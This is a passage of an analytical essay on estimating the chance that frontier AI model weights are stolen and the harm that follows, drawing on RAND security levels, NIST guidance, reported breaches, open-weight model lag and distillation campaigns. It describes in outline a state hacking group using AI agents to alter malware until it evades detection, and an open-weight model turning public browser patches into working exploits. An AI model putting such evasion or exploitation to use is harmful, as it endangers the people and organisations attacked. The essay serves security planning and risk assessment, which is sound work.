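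States are usually limited more by their priorities than by their ability. RAND says that even the most advanced states rarely mount operations in the top class (OC5), but that the leading cyber powers can run standard operations (OC4) more than 100 times a year. The developer has to guess where its model ranks among another government's targets, though its own government may have useful intelligence. RAND also assumes that the state is foreign and working in secret, and notes that a company will find it much harder to protect its weights if its own country's intelligence services are prepared to use state power against it at home.

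The estimated cost of an attack can be a misleading guide to how hard attackers will try. RAND gives the example of somebody pricing a serious flaw in the Chrome browser at $500,000. A state may already own such a flaw and be able to reuse it for very little, so the full price overstates the obstacle.

Red-team and penetration tests are the best evidence a developer can produce about its own defences. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the company's designs and code, and SL4 adds deliberate attempts to extract the weights. If the testers succeed, they have found a route that works, and the company can close it. A failed attempt is weaker evidence because testers generally have less time than a patient attacker and can't blackmail anyone. Even if ten equally skilled teams each had a 26 percent chance of success, all ten would still fail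 about one time in twenty.

The chance of theft rises with the number of people who can reach the weights. In the table, 40 employees with a 1 in 2,000 chance each add up to 2 percent a year. With 400 employees, the total would be 18 percent. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless access is limited to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary or unworkable. The estimate should also distinguish between employees who can copy the files and those who can only use them through a restricted interface. Broad access helps outside attackers too, because each authorized employee has an account they could take over.

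Detection reduces the chance of theft only if it comes in time to interrupt the copying. This is why RAND's experts argued heatedly about capping how fast data can leave systems that hold weights. Some thought a cap would be extremely useful and have little effect on legitimate work, while others thought it would be ineffective and very disruptive. If Brown and colleagues are right that compression can cut the copying time from months to days, the security team has much less time to notice the theft.

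### How yearly chances accumulate

A developer may need to protect a model for several years. If the chance of theft in any one year is p, the chance of getting through that year safely is 1 − p. The chance of getting through t years in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself t times, so the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − p)^t

| Yearly chance | Over 3 years | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
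|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 12% | 32% | 47% | 72% |

For small chances over short periods, multiplying p by t gives nearly the same answer, but at 12 percent a year over ten years it would give 120 percent, which is impossible. The relevant period ends when the weights are no longer worth stealing, perhaps because an equally capable model is free to download, or when the developer has destroyed every copy.

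The formula uses the same p for every year, but p is unlikely to stay constant while attackers and defences are both changing. A developer can instead estimate the chance of no theft in each year, multiply these chances, and subtract the result from 1. If the yearly chance of theft rises from 2 to 5 to 10 percent, the chance of at least one theft over the three years is 1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90), or about 16 percent.

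Uncertainty about p also affects the estimated chance of theft over several years. Suppose a company thinks its yearly chance is equally likely to be 1 percent or 19 percent, depending on whether a foreign agency has taken an interest. The average is 10 percent, and putting that into the formula gives 41 percent over five years. The correct method is to calculate the five-year chance for each case (5 percent and 65 percent) and average the results, which gives 35 percent. The two answers differ because the years are not independent, since an agency that is interested this year will probably still be interested next year.

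### Weaknesses shared by several routes

The same problem arises with routes into a company and with layers of defence. Suppose a thief could reach the weights by any of three routes, and each has a 10 percent chance of being open. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one is open is about 27 percent. If instead all three share a login system, and a flaw in that system would open them all but nothing else would open any of them, the chance is 10 percent.

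With layers of defence the error goes the other way, and wrongly assuming independence can greatly understate the risk. If a thief has to get through three independent layers, each with a 10 percent chance of failing, all three will fail only 0.1 percent of the time. If the layers would all fail because of the same flaw, the chance is 10 percent, a hundred times higher. The middle column below assumes a single shared flaw that has a 5 percent chance of existing and accounts for half of each route's or layer's weakness.

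| | Fully independent | Partly shared weakness | Fully shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of three routes is open | 27% | 19% | 10% |
| All three layers fail | 0.1% | 5% | 10% |

Even a partly shared weakness makes the layered defence fifty times more likely to fail than the calculation suggests. Before multiplying the failure rates of its safeguards, a developer should therefore check whether they share a weakness, such as an administrator who can switch off several of them. RAND's requirement that the layers be independent is demanding for the same reason.

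Companies can also share weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #192* that red-teamers got into Anthropic's Slack, the messaging service its staff use, through flaws in third-party software, and that OpenAI also relies heavily on Slack. If the same flaw exposed both companies, two thefts in the same month would be much more likely than multiplying their separate estimates would suggest. This matters more to a government estimating the chance that several frontier models leak at once than to either developer.

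### How secure OpenAI and Anthropic are now

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House's National Security Council and has looked into both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

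Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) credits RAND only with writing the standards behind the assessment. Reuters could not independently verify the story, so it is unclear how much the reviewers saw. An outsider can overlook good protections inside the company or fail to discover that a policy isn't followed, so the assessment could be too harsh or too lenient.

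Still, the disagreement is fairly narrow. Nobody quoted in the coverage puts either company at SL4, and Anthropic's own August risk report, as Faisal notes, treats state attackers with novel attack methods as beyond its safeguards. *Closing the AI Security Gap* had already judged frontier developers to be broadly at SL3, though it credited Anthropic with a few measures close to SL4, such as allowing only approved programs to run. In June 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported that researchers from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, had found "pitiful" protection against espionage at some leading labs.

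For a company at SL3, the chance that a state steals the weights depends mainly on whether a capable state tries. RAND designed SL3 to stop syndicates and insiders, so the rating is no reason to be confident that a serious state operation would fail. A company just below SL3 may also be poorly protected in some ways against its own employees. Even a company fully at SL3 is only "likely" to stop the kinds of attacker that SL3 is designed for. If "likely" means 80 percent of the time, at least one of five independent attempts would have a 67 percent chance of succeeding.

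According to Mehta, Rosen told the Financial Times that to move up a level, the companies would need to cut their systems off from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can reach, which could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the labs could do much more and that the government should require it. A developer that expects to reach SL4 in two years should estimate the chance of theft until then using its present defences, not its planned ones.

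### Known incidents and thefts nobody hears about

Few cases of stolen weights are public. RAND counts the Meta and Mistral leaks among them. According to press accounts, Meta's weights were leaked by outside researchers and Mistral's by an employee of an early customer. Both had received the weights legitimately, so neither leak required hacking the developer. A developer that shares weights with partners needs to include the partners' security and staff in its estimate.

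Several other breaches exposed information other than model weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. In March 2026, Anthropic misconfigured its website software and revealed information about Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, earlier than intended. Later that month it accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

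The incident closest to a theft came in April 2026, when unauthorized users reached Mythos Preview through an outside contractor's access. It happened on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which offered the model to a limited group. The reported breach involved using the model, not copying its weights. It would count as theft under NIST's 2024 draft if the users broke through security to get in, but only as unauthorized access under a definition limited to copying. Under either definition, it is useful evidence that outsiders can get around a deliberate restriction through a contractor's access.

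Insiders have taken AI secrets too. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said Ding had spent about a year copying confidential files on Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The files were not model weights, but the case shows that an employee at a company with a large security team can keep copying confidential files for a long time.

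We can't conclude from such a short list that theft is rare. A thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. RAND says that most skilled, persistent hacking groups stay inside a system for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep thefts quiet, and the law does not always require them to report.

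Even if every theft were reported, a record with no thefts would be consistent with a wide range of theft rates. If five companies each guarded a frontier model for four years, and each had a 14 percent chance of theft per year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none of them lost its weights. If only one theft in ten became public, all five companies could lose their weights every year and there would still be a 12 percent chance of no public case.

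Breaches at other well-defended organisations give a better idea of what a state can do. RAND lists US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft among those that suffered severe breaches despite heavy investment in security. RAND picked these well-known failures as examples, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed. But they make it hard to defend a very low estimate of the chance of theft from a developer that a capable state has targeted.

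### AI tools for attackers and defenders

RAND's scores date from 2024, and AI has since become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between discovering a flaw and confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. The essay also cites a UK government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months. At that rate, a year-old feasibility score would predate at least three doublings.

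Companies have often relied on having more time than this to install fixes. RAND describes a breach at the password storage company LastPass that began with a software flaw on an employee's home computer. The software's vendor had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. A company that updated its software every week was reasonably safe when attackers needed months to exploit a new flaw, but it is exposed for most of the week if they need only ten hours.

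AI also changes what each of RAND's attacker classes can afford. A crime syndicate in OC3 has up to $1 million, enough to buy two of the $500,000 browser flaws in RAND's example. If AI cut the price to $50,000, the same syndicate could buy twenty, and its operation would start to look like one RAND would have expected from a state. The developer would then have to raise its estimate of the chance that each criminal attempt succeeds, and probably its estimate of the number of attempts as well.

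There are signs that this is already happening. In December 2026, the New York Times reported that hackers with suspected links to China had breached several US government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. According to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), they used an AI tool called Artex, which can automate attacks and help hackers target multiple organisations. An earlier open letter from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations warned that AI was making sophisticated attacks cheaper and more accessible (Sabin, 2026, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*). Some of the signatories sell cybersecurity and so have an interest in raising the alarm, but the breaches suggest that the warning was reasonable.

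Defenders can use the same tools. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, September 2026) describes a break-in that was part of a bug-hunting programme, in which outsiders look for flaws so that the company can fix them. Frontier developers have an advantage because they can use their strongest unreleased models to find flaws in their own systems before any attacker has a comparable model. But they depend on suppliers to fix flaws in other companies' products, and finding bugs doesn't stop a bribed employee. As software gets harder to break into, attackers may target staff and buildings instead, so the chance of theft may not fall as much as the number of software flaws.

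Encryption has also become a less certain protection. RAND's benchmarks include encrypting the weights from SL1 upwards. According to Faisal, the US National Security Agency warned on 2 December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Outsiders don't know which methods are affected, so they can't say how much the discoveries weaken the protection of weights. Developers that know the details should check whether their own storage and logins depend on those methods.

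### The chance of losing training techniques

Model theft also includes stealing the information needed to recreate a model, which requires a separate estimate. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied RAND's method to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI models better or cheaper to train. They identified 44 attack vectors in nine categories and defined five insight security levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker.

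Stealing a developer's techniques depends less on the thief's resources than stealing its weights does. Participants in the study rated gathering intelligence from people and other routes outside cybersecurity as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. So even if a developer has nearly ruled out criminals stealing its weights, it can't use the same reasoning to rule out criminals stealing its techniques.

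The main defence is compartmentalization, which means telling each employee only about the parts of the work they need to know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the higher levels to be more disruptive for techniques than for weights, because the restrictions have to cover conversations, travel and documents as well as a set of files. They accept that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its techniques if it thinks attackers want the weights more.

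The two estimates are linked, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them. Stolen techniques can also let an adversary train its own models with much less computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, an adversary two years behind could use stolen techniques to train an equally good model with about an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need.

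## Estimating the harm that follows a theft

Copying a model's weights doesn't hurt anyone by itself. To estimate the harm that could follow, a developer has to find out what the model can do without its safeguards, then consider who would use it and what else they would need. The developer also has to subtract the harm the same people could do with a model they can download for free.

### Testing the model a thief would have

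A developer that asks its public model for help with hacking may get only refusals, which score low whether or not the model could answer correctly. To estimate the harm from theft, the developer needs to test a version that doesn't refuse. It can use a copy saved before refusal training, or fine-tune the finished model to stop refusing.

In its 2025 draft, NIST suggests testing the model without safeguards, with them, and as part of a finished product. Evaluators should also get the best performance they can by rewording prompts, fine-tuning the model and adding scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan, run other programs and check its own work. In joint pilot studies, the US and UK AI safety institutes found that models did better on DNA and protein sequence tasks when they could run Python code and use bioinformatics packages. Much of that software is free, so a thief would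 have it too.

The thief's further training is harder to imitate. NIST lists fine-tuning on private datasets as something a capable attacker might do. An intelligence agency may have records of its own past operations, which no developer could obtain for a test. The developer can train on the best data it has, but should treat the result as a minimum estimate.

A stolen model can also become more useful after the theft, even though its weights stay the same. NIST notes that users often find new ways to improve a system's performance once it is in use, and suggests forecasting how much it will gain from tools and scaffolding. If somebody publishes a better hacking scaffold next year, the thief can download it and run the stolen model with it.

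### Kinds of test

The cheapest tests are automated benchmarks, which are sets of hundreds or thousands of questions that a computer can mark. NIST suggests using them first, to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A model that fails easy virology questions probably can't guide anyone through difficult laboratory work.

Frontier models now pass many of these tests, so the benchmarks rule out less than they used to. The UK institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. When a model passes, the developer needs a more expensive test, because passing doesn't prove that the model would enable an attack.

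Task evaluations test whether the model can produce something a user would want, such as a complete set of instructions or a working program. Experts usually mark the result against a rubric. In cybersecurity the marking can be automatic, because the model either breaks into the test network or doesn't.

In expert reviews, specialists question the model at length, sometimes playing a malicious user, and judge how much its answers would help. NIST recommends a structured format because different experts may judge the same answer differently. Experts can also misjudge how much an answer would help a beginner, since instructions that a virologist finds clear may be useless to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

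Uplift studies measure directly how much a model helps. Researchers give two groups the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. NIST considers this generally more reliable than expert review. Some studies cover only computer-based work, and others have participants plan every stage of an attack without carrying any of it out. In the most expensive studies, participants work in a laboratory, usually with a harmless substitute for the dangerous agent.

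The participants should be about as skilled as the people in the threat profile, and NIST advises testing the participants' skill instead of asking them to rate it. Researchers also need to stop the groups from sharing information and give participants time to learn to use the model. Laboratory studies should allow several attempts at each task, because people typically improve a lot after failing.

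A small uplift study can easily miss a dangerous effect. Suppose 4 out of 40 people succeed without the model and 6 out of 40 succeed with it. The success rate rises from 10 to 15 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +19 percentage points. The model may be no help, or it may nearly triple the success rate. A developer could truthfully report "no significant uplift" in either case. NIST therefore wants samples large enough to rule out worrying effects. It also suggests looking closely at the best performers, who may pose a serious risk even if the average participant gained little.

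A developer that can't afford a laboratory study can compare its model with one that somebody else has tested. In NIST's example, a developer finds that its model is much worse at troubleshooting questions than a model that gave people substantial help in the laboratory, and concludes that the risk is manageable. That inference is weak, because a model can be much less capable than a dangerous one and still be dangerous. The comparison would be more reassuring if the other model had given no real help.

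### Allowing for a thief with more time or money

NIST asks evaluators to account for any gap between the effort they put into a test and the effort an attacker could make. Two sets of hacking tests from early 2026 show how large that gap can be.

AISI tested seven models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, according to *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, an unofficial summary. The attack would take a human expert an estimated 14 hours. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8 steps on average, or 15.6 with extended time. It completed 22 steps in its best run. A thief can try many times and needs to succeed only once, so the best run may be more informative than the average for estimating theft risk.

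The other tests used OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, also an unofficial summary, reports that the model succeeded half the time on tasks that take human experts about 3.1 hours. When the evaluators reran only its failed attempts with a budget of 10 million tokens, that figure rose to 10.5 hours. Some of the improvement probably came from the second chance rather than the larger budget, because the model's earlier successes still counted. But a thief would also retry failures, so the higher figure is arguably the right one here.

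These scores are already out of date. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview brought some of the biggest gains it had recorded on long hacking tasks, in the spring of 2026. The effect of the budget still matters for newer models, though. A developer can run the same test at several budgets, and if the score is still rising at the largest one, the developer hasn't found the limit of what a rich thief could do.

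Evaluators can also compensate by making the task easier. NIST suggests giving testers extra access to the model or dividing a complex task into parts. If a study allows only a few hours for a project that normally takes weeks, the researchers should shrink the task to match. A developer can then add a margin of safety by assuming that the real risk is somewhat higher than the measured one.

### What stands between theft and harm

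The thief first has to run the model. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte. Holding them takes 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus more memory to process requests. A criminal gang could rent that many chips or break into someone else's machines. The necessary software is public, because people who run large open-weight models need it too. One set of machines might be enough for a small team, but a campaign against thousands of targets would need many more.

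NIST notes that serious harm usually requires a chain of tasks, and that a model may help with only some of them. Suppose an attack has four steps, and a group's chances of managing them are 50, 10, 20 and 50 percent. Its chance of completing all four is 0.5 percent. If a stolen model raises the group's chance of managing the second step from 10 to 60 percent, the overall chance rises sixfold, to 3 percent. Even perfect help with that step couldn't raise the overall chance above 5 percent. The estimate therefore depends on whether the model helps with the step the group was least likely to manage.

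NIST divides the obstacles to chemical and biological weapons into technical, operational and motivational. Models can help most with the technical obstacles, such as gaps in scientific knowledge and failed experiments. They can help less with the operational ones, such as getting laboratories, equipment and money, and buying from suppliers that screen their customers. NIST adds that controls on physical materials may affect the real risk much more than the model does.

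Motivation is easy to overlook. Few people want to commit mass murder, and the difficulty or the fear of getting caught deters some who do. NIST warns that a model could make a complex project seem more manageable and reduce the need for collaborators. An attacker with fewer collaborators is also less likely to be reported to the police. A model could therefore raise the risk even if it taught an attacker very little science.

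Hacking has fewer physical obstacles, so more depends on how quickly people fix their software. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Lee (2026) tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has over 200 million users, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The controlled test doesn't measure how many real victims an attacker would reach, but it shows that this kind of attack requires little money and no stolen weights.

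Society's capacity to respond also varies. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical software flaws in October 2026 and cites a Wall Street Journal report that emergency responders were strained. Lambert thought the extra people and resources going into repairs looked like "the system working". A stolen hacking model would probably do more damage in a month like that, and less after companies had fixed the flaws it was good at finding.

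### The mismatch between thieves and mass killers

States have the best chance of stealing a frontier model, but they are not the most likely to use one for indiscriminate mass killing, because they have territory and people to lose if others retaliate. Most of the small groups and individuals who might want to kill as many people as possible would struggle to get past a frontier developer's security.

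States also tend to gain less from a model's scientific help because they already have experts and laboratories. NIST makes a similar point about actors who would probably succeed without the model. It suggests that developers can manage many chemical and biological risks by checking who their users are and limiting what those users can do. It also suggests that developers may not need the strongest protection for weights unless their threat assessment identifies sophisticated, well-resourced attackers.

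This is a good reason not to multiply a state's chance of stealing a model by a terrorist's willingness to use it, but a much weaker reason to ignore theft by states, which have other uses for a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage operation that the company links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The operators used Claude at every stage and targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security products detected their malware, AI agents modified it until it went undetected. In one break-in, the operators copied a North African government authority's database, which held more than 300,000 national identity records.

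The operators did all this through Anthropic's service, so the company could detect and disrupt the operation, which it couldn't have done with a stolen copy. They also used weaker models, since Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models. The report is less useful for measuring how much Claude helped. Anthropic judges uplift by an operation's speed, scale and depth, but its case studies have no comparison group, and it has an interest in showing that it catches misuse.

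A state's stolen copy may also end up with someone else. An official could sell it, a contractor could leak it, or another hacker could steal it. After the first theft, the weights are only as safe as the state's security. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and other attackers soon used one of them in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which spread around the world.

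Even a modest chance that a government's stolen copy of the weights leaks matters, although the government has good reason to guard it. A leak would help its rivals and might expose the theft. In the invented example in the previous section, the foreign agency had a 10 percent chance of stealing the weights in a year, and ransomware gangs had a 1 percent chance. If the agency's copy had a 10 percent chance of later reaching criminals, that route alone would give them another 1 percent chance of getting the weights, about as much as their own attempts.

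Criminals have less reason to keep a stolen model to themselves. Anthropic reports that extortion groups sell stolen data and access to the networks they break into. One attacker took a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

The mismatch may also be shrinking. Anthropic says lone individuals and loosely connected criminals have recently run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. If AI helps such people break into ordinary companies, it may eventually help them steal weights too. An estimator who assumes only states will steal weights needs a reason to think this won't happen during the period the estimate covers.

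### Marginal risk

The marginal risk from theft is the expected harm if someone steals the model, minus the expected harm if nobody does. Everything else available to the attackers is the same in both cases.

Suppose a ransomware gang can do $10 million of damage a year with the best free model and $16 million with a stolen frontier model. The theft adds $6 million a year. Some months later, another company publishes a free model that is just as good as the stolen one. The theft no longer adds anything, but the damage the gang can do without it has risen from $10 million to $16 million a year.

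The main reason to use marginal risk is that it measures what security can prevent. In this example, perfect protection of the weights would save $6 million a year at first and nothing later. A company that counted the full $16 million would spend too much on protecting the weights, money that might do more good fixing the software that gangs attack. Using marginal risk also avoids attributing harm to a model for providing information that anyone could find with a search engine.

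The result depends heavily on the baseline, which should include the free models and other tools that the attackers can get. It shouldn't treat a rival's closed weights as public, because the attackers would have to steal those too. The service a rival offers its customers is a partial alternative, depending on how well its safeguards work.

### How far open-weight models trail

The best free alternative to a stolen model is usually an open-weight model, so the time by which open models lag behind closed ones is a rough measure of how long a theft gives someone an advantage. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a general index and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached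 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model, scored 368.

Estimates of open-weight models' lag in hacking are mostly longer. They include those in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from AISI's later tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and in Barry's Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives another general estimate, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

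| Source and date | Ability | Open-weight model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Trend across models | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
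| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

The measured gap between open and closed models can vary a lot even for one open model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in hacking, a smaller gap. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading US models at investigating attacks and finding software flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). But CAISI judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. A developer should use the test closest to the skill in its threat profile, because a general average could hide a different gap in that skill.

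An analyst can convert a gap in months into a rough difference in ability. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. With a lag of 4.4 months, the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as the best open model can. When the closed model can manage a 12-hour task, the open one can manage about seven hours. A thief would gain the difference, which might matter a great deal for an attack that takes ten hours and hardly at all for one that takes three.

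Most of these estimates count from the closed model's public release, though Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Using AISI's July estimate, someone who steals a model three months before its release could therefore have a lead of seven to ten months in hacking, while someone who steals it four months after release might have hardly any lead. The gap also changes between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open model had appeared.

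If a thief posts the weights online, everyone gets the model's abilities months earlier than they otherwise would. AISI describes this gap as advance notice that such abilities will soon be available without a closed developer's protections. Defenders can use the closed model during those months to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything equally good, and a public leak takes that time away. So the marginal harm can be serious even when the gap is short, if defenders would have made most of the repairs in that period.

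The danger can also rise while the gap between open and closed models holds steady. In its December tests, AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had stayed about the same since July, but that openly available models had become more capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither could complete AISI's hardest one.

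### Distillation campaigns

Some open-weight models may have kept up partly by copying closed ones. The NSA, CISA and FBI warned about this in a joint advisory in September 2026. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They call this kind of copying, known as distillation, the core of the companies' development strategy, and think the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

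According to the agencies, the companies got around regional restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations", which make requests hard to trace. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. Anthropic had alleged in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Fox News reported.

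The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the predecessor of today's leading open-weight model. They also say that DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until that September. This may be a mistake about dates, and it doesn't undermine the general accusation, but it is a reason to be careful about claims that a particular model was used to train another.

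The agencies recommend sharing information between AI companies and cloud providers, and watching for signs such as new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage. They also advise slightly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training.

If these measures work, the open-weight gap could widen, which would make stolen weights more valuable for longer. Companies that lose access to a closed model's answers might also have more reason to want its weights. A developer that improves its defences against distillation should therefore raise its estimate of the harm from theft, and possibly of the number of attempts. Conversely, a developer that does little about distillation may help create the free models it later uses as a baseline.

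A distilled model is not always a good substitute for a stolen one. Brown and colleagues observe that imitations are usually much worse. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes distillation as transferring abilities with "minimal performance loss", but it is describing the technique in general, including its authorised use, and an outsider with only the model's answers has less to work with. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, wrote more cautiously that distilled models can appear comparable on "select benchmarks", according to ASIS International.

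The result also depends on what the distiller wanted to copy. The agencies list mainly commercial skills, such as coding, writing and customer service. A model distilled for those skills might be nearly as good as the original for a hacker but much worse for someone seeking help with biology. A distilled model is closer to a stolen one in its lack of safeguards. Anthropic argues that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's protections, and Kratsios warns that their makers can deliberately remove them.

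### When every developer points to the others

The main objection to marginal risk is that it can leave nobody responsible. Suppose five companies publish equally capable open-weight models, which together raise the gang's damage from $10 million to $16 million a year. If any one company withdrew its model, the gang would use another and still do $16 million of damage. Each company can correctly say that its own marginal risk is zero, although together they have added $6 million a year.

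The same thing can happen gradually. Suppose each new open model adds 5 percent to the expected harm, and every developer refuses to publish anything that adds more than 6 percent. Because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, the expected harm more than doubles after 15 releases (1.05^15 ≈ 2.08), even though no developer exceeds its limit.

The objection is weaker for a closed developer whose model is well ahead of anything public, because a thief would gain something unavailable elsewhere. It is stronger once the model is a few months old, when the developer may reduce its security because open models have caught up. If its rivals reason the same way, several slightly different models could become easier to steal at once. A criminal who combines them, using each for what it does best, may gain more than any one company estimated by comparing its own model with open ones.

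One remedy is to compare each model with the tools available on a fixed date, so that small increases add up instead of disappearing into the baseline. But this would hold a company responsible for harm that it can't prevent by guarding its weights, and the older the date, the less useful the result would be for judging the value of better security.

An estimate can report the total risk as well as the marginal risk. NIST's appendix on chemical and biological misuse lists both baseline and marginal risk as considerations. A developer can use the marginal figure to judge how much harm it would prevent by protecting its weights. The total is more useful to a government deciding how much to spend on hospitals, disease surveillance or software repairs, since victims need the same protection whether the attacker stole the model or downloaded it.

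## Combining likelihood and harm into one estimate

For each kind of attacker, a developer can multiply the estimated likelihood that the attacker steals the model by the estimated likelihood that the theft leads to serious harm, then add up the results. This is the simplest way to combine the estimates, and it makes it easy to see which guesses affect the total most. NIST's 2024 draft asked developers to combine the estimates but gave no method.

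### The formula

Yearly risk = (T₁ × H₁) + (T₂ × H₂) + … + (Tₙ × Hₙ)

The numbers 1 to n stand for classes of attacker, such as criminal groups, insiders and states. T is the chance that a class steals the weights in the coming year. H is the chance that such a theft leads to serious harm. The harm may come years later, but it counts towards the year of the theft, because that is when better security could have prevented it.

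The developer has to define "serious harm" in advance, clearly enough that people could agree afterwards whether it had happened. California's definition of catastrophic risk, with thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage, would work. Under a threshold like this, 60 deaths count the same as 60,000, so a developer that worries most about the worst cases can repeat the calculation with a higher threshold and a lower tolerance.

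H should include only marginal harm, so a disaster that the same people would have caused with a freely available model doesn't count. Each route to the weights should belong to only one class. If a foreign agency bribes an employee, the developer can list that theft under states or under insiders, but listing it under both would count the same risk twice.

### A worked example

The table shows the calculation for a company with a tolerance of 10 in 10,000 a year. All the numbers are invented and separate from those in earlier examples.

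| Attacker class | Chance of theft in a year (T) | Chance of serious harm if stolen (H) | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 1% | 2% | 2 in 10,000 |
| Insider | 0.5% | 2% | 1 in 10,000 |
| State | 5% | 0.2% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | | | 4 in 10,000 |

The total is well within the company's tolerance. Adding the rows overstates the chance of at least one disaster, because it counts cases where two thefts each lead to a disaster twice, but the difference is negligible with risks this small.

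The state is five times as likely as the criminals to steal the model but adds half as much risk, because the company thinks a state is much less likely to cause an indiscriminate disaster. The company could arrive at its 0.2 percent estimate for the state by assuming that the state would never cause such a disaster itself, but that its copy has a 10 percent chance of reaching criminals, who would have a 2 percent chance of doing serious harm with it.

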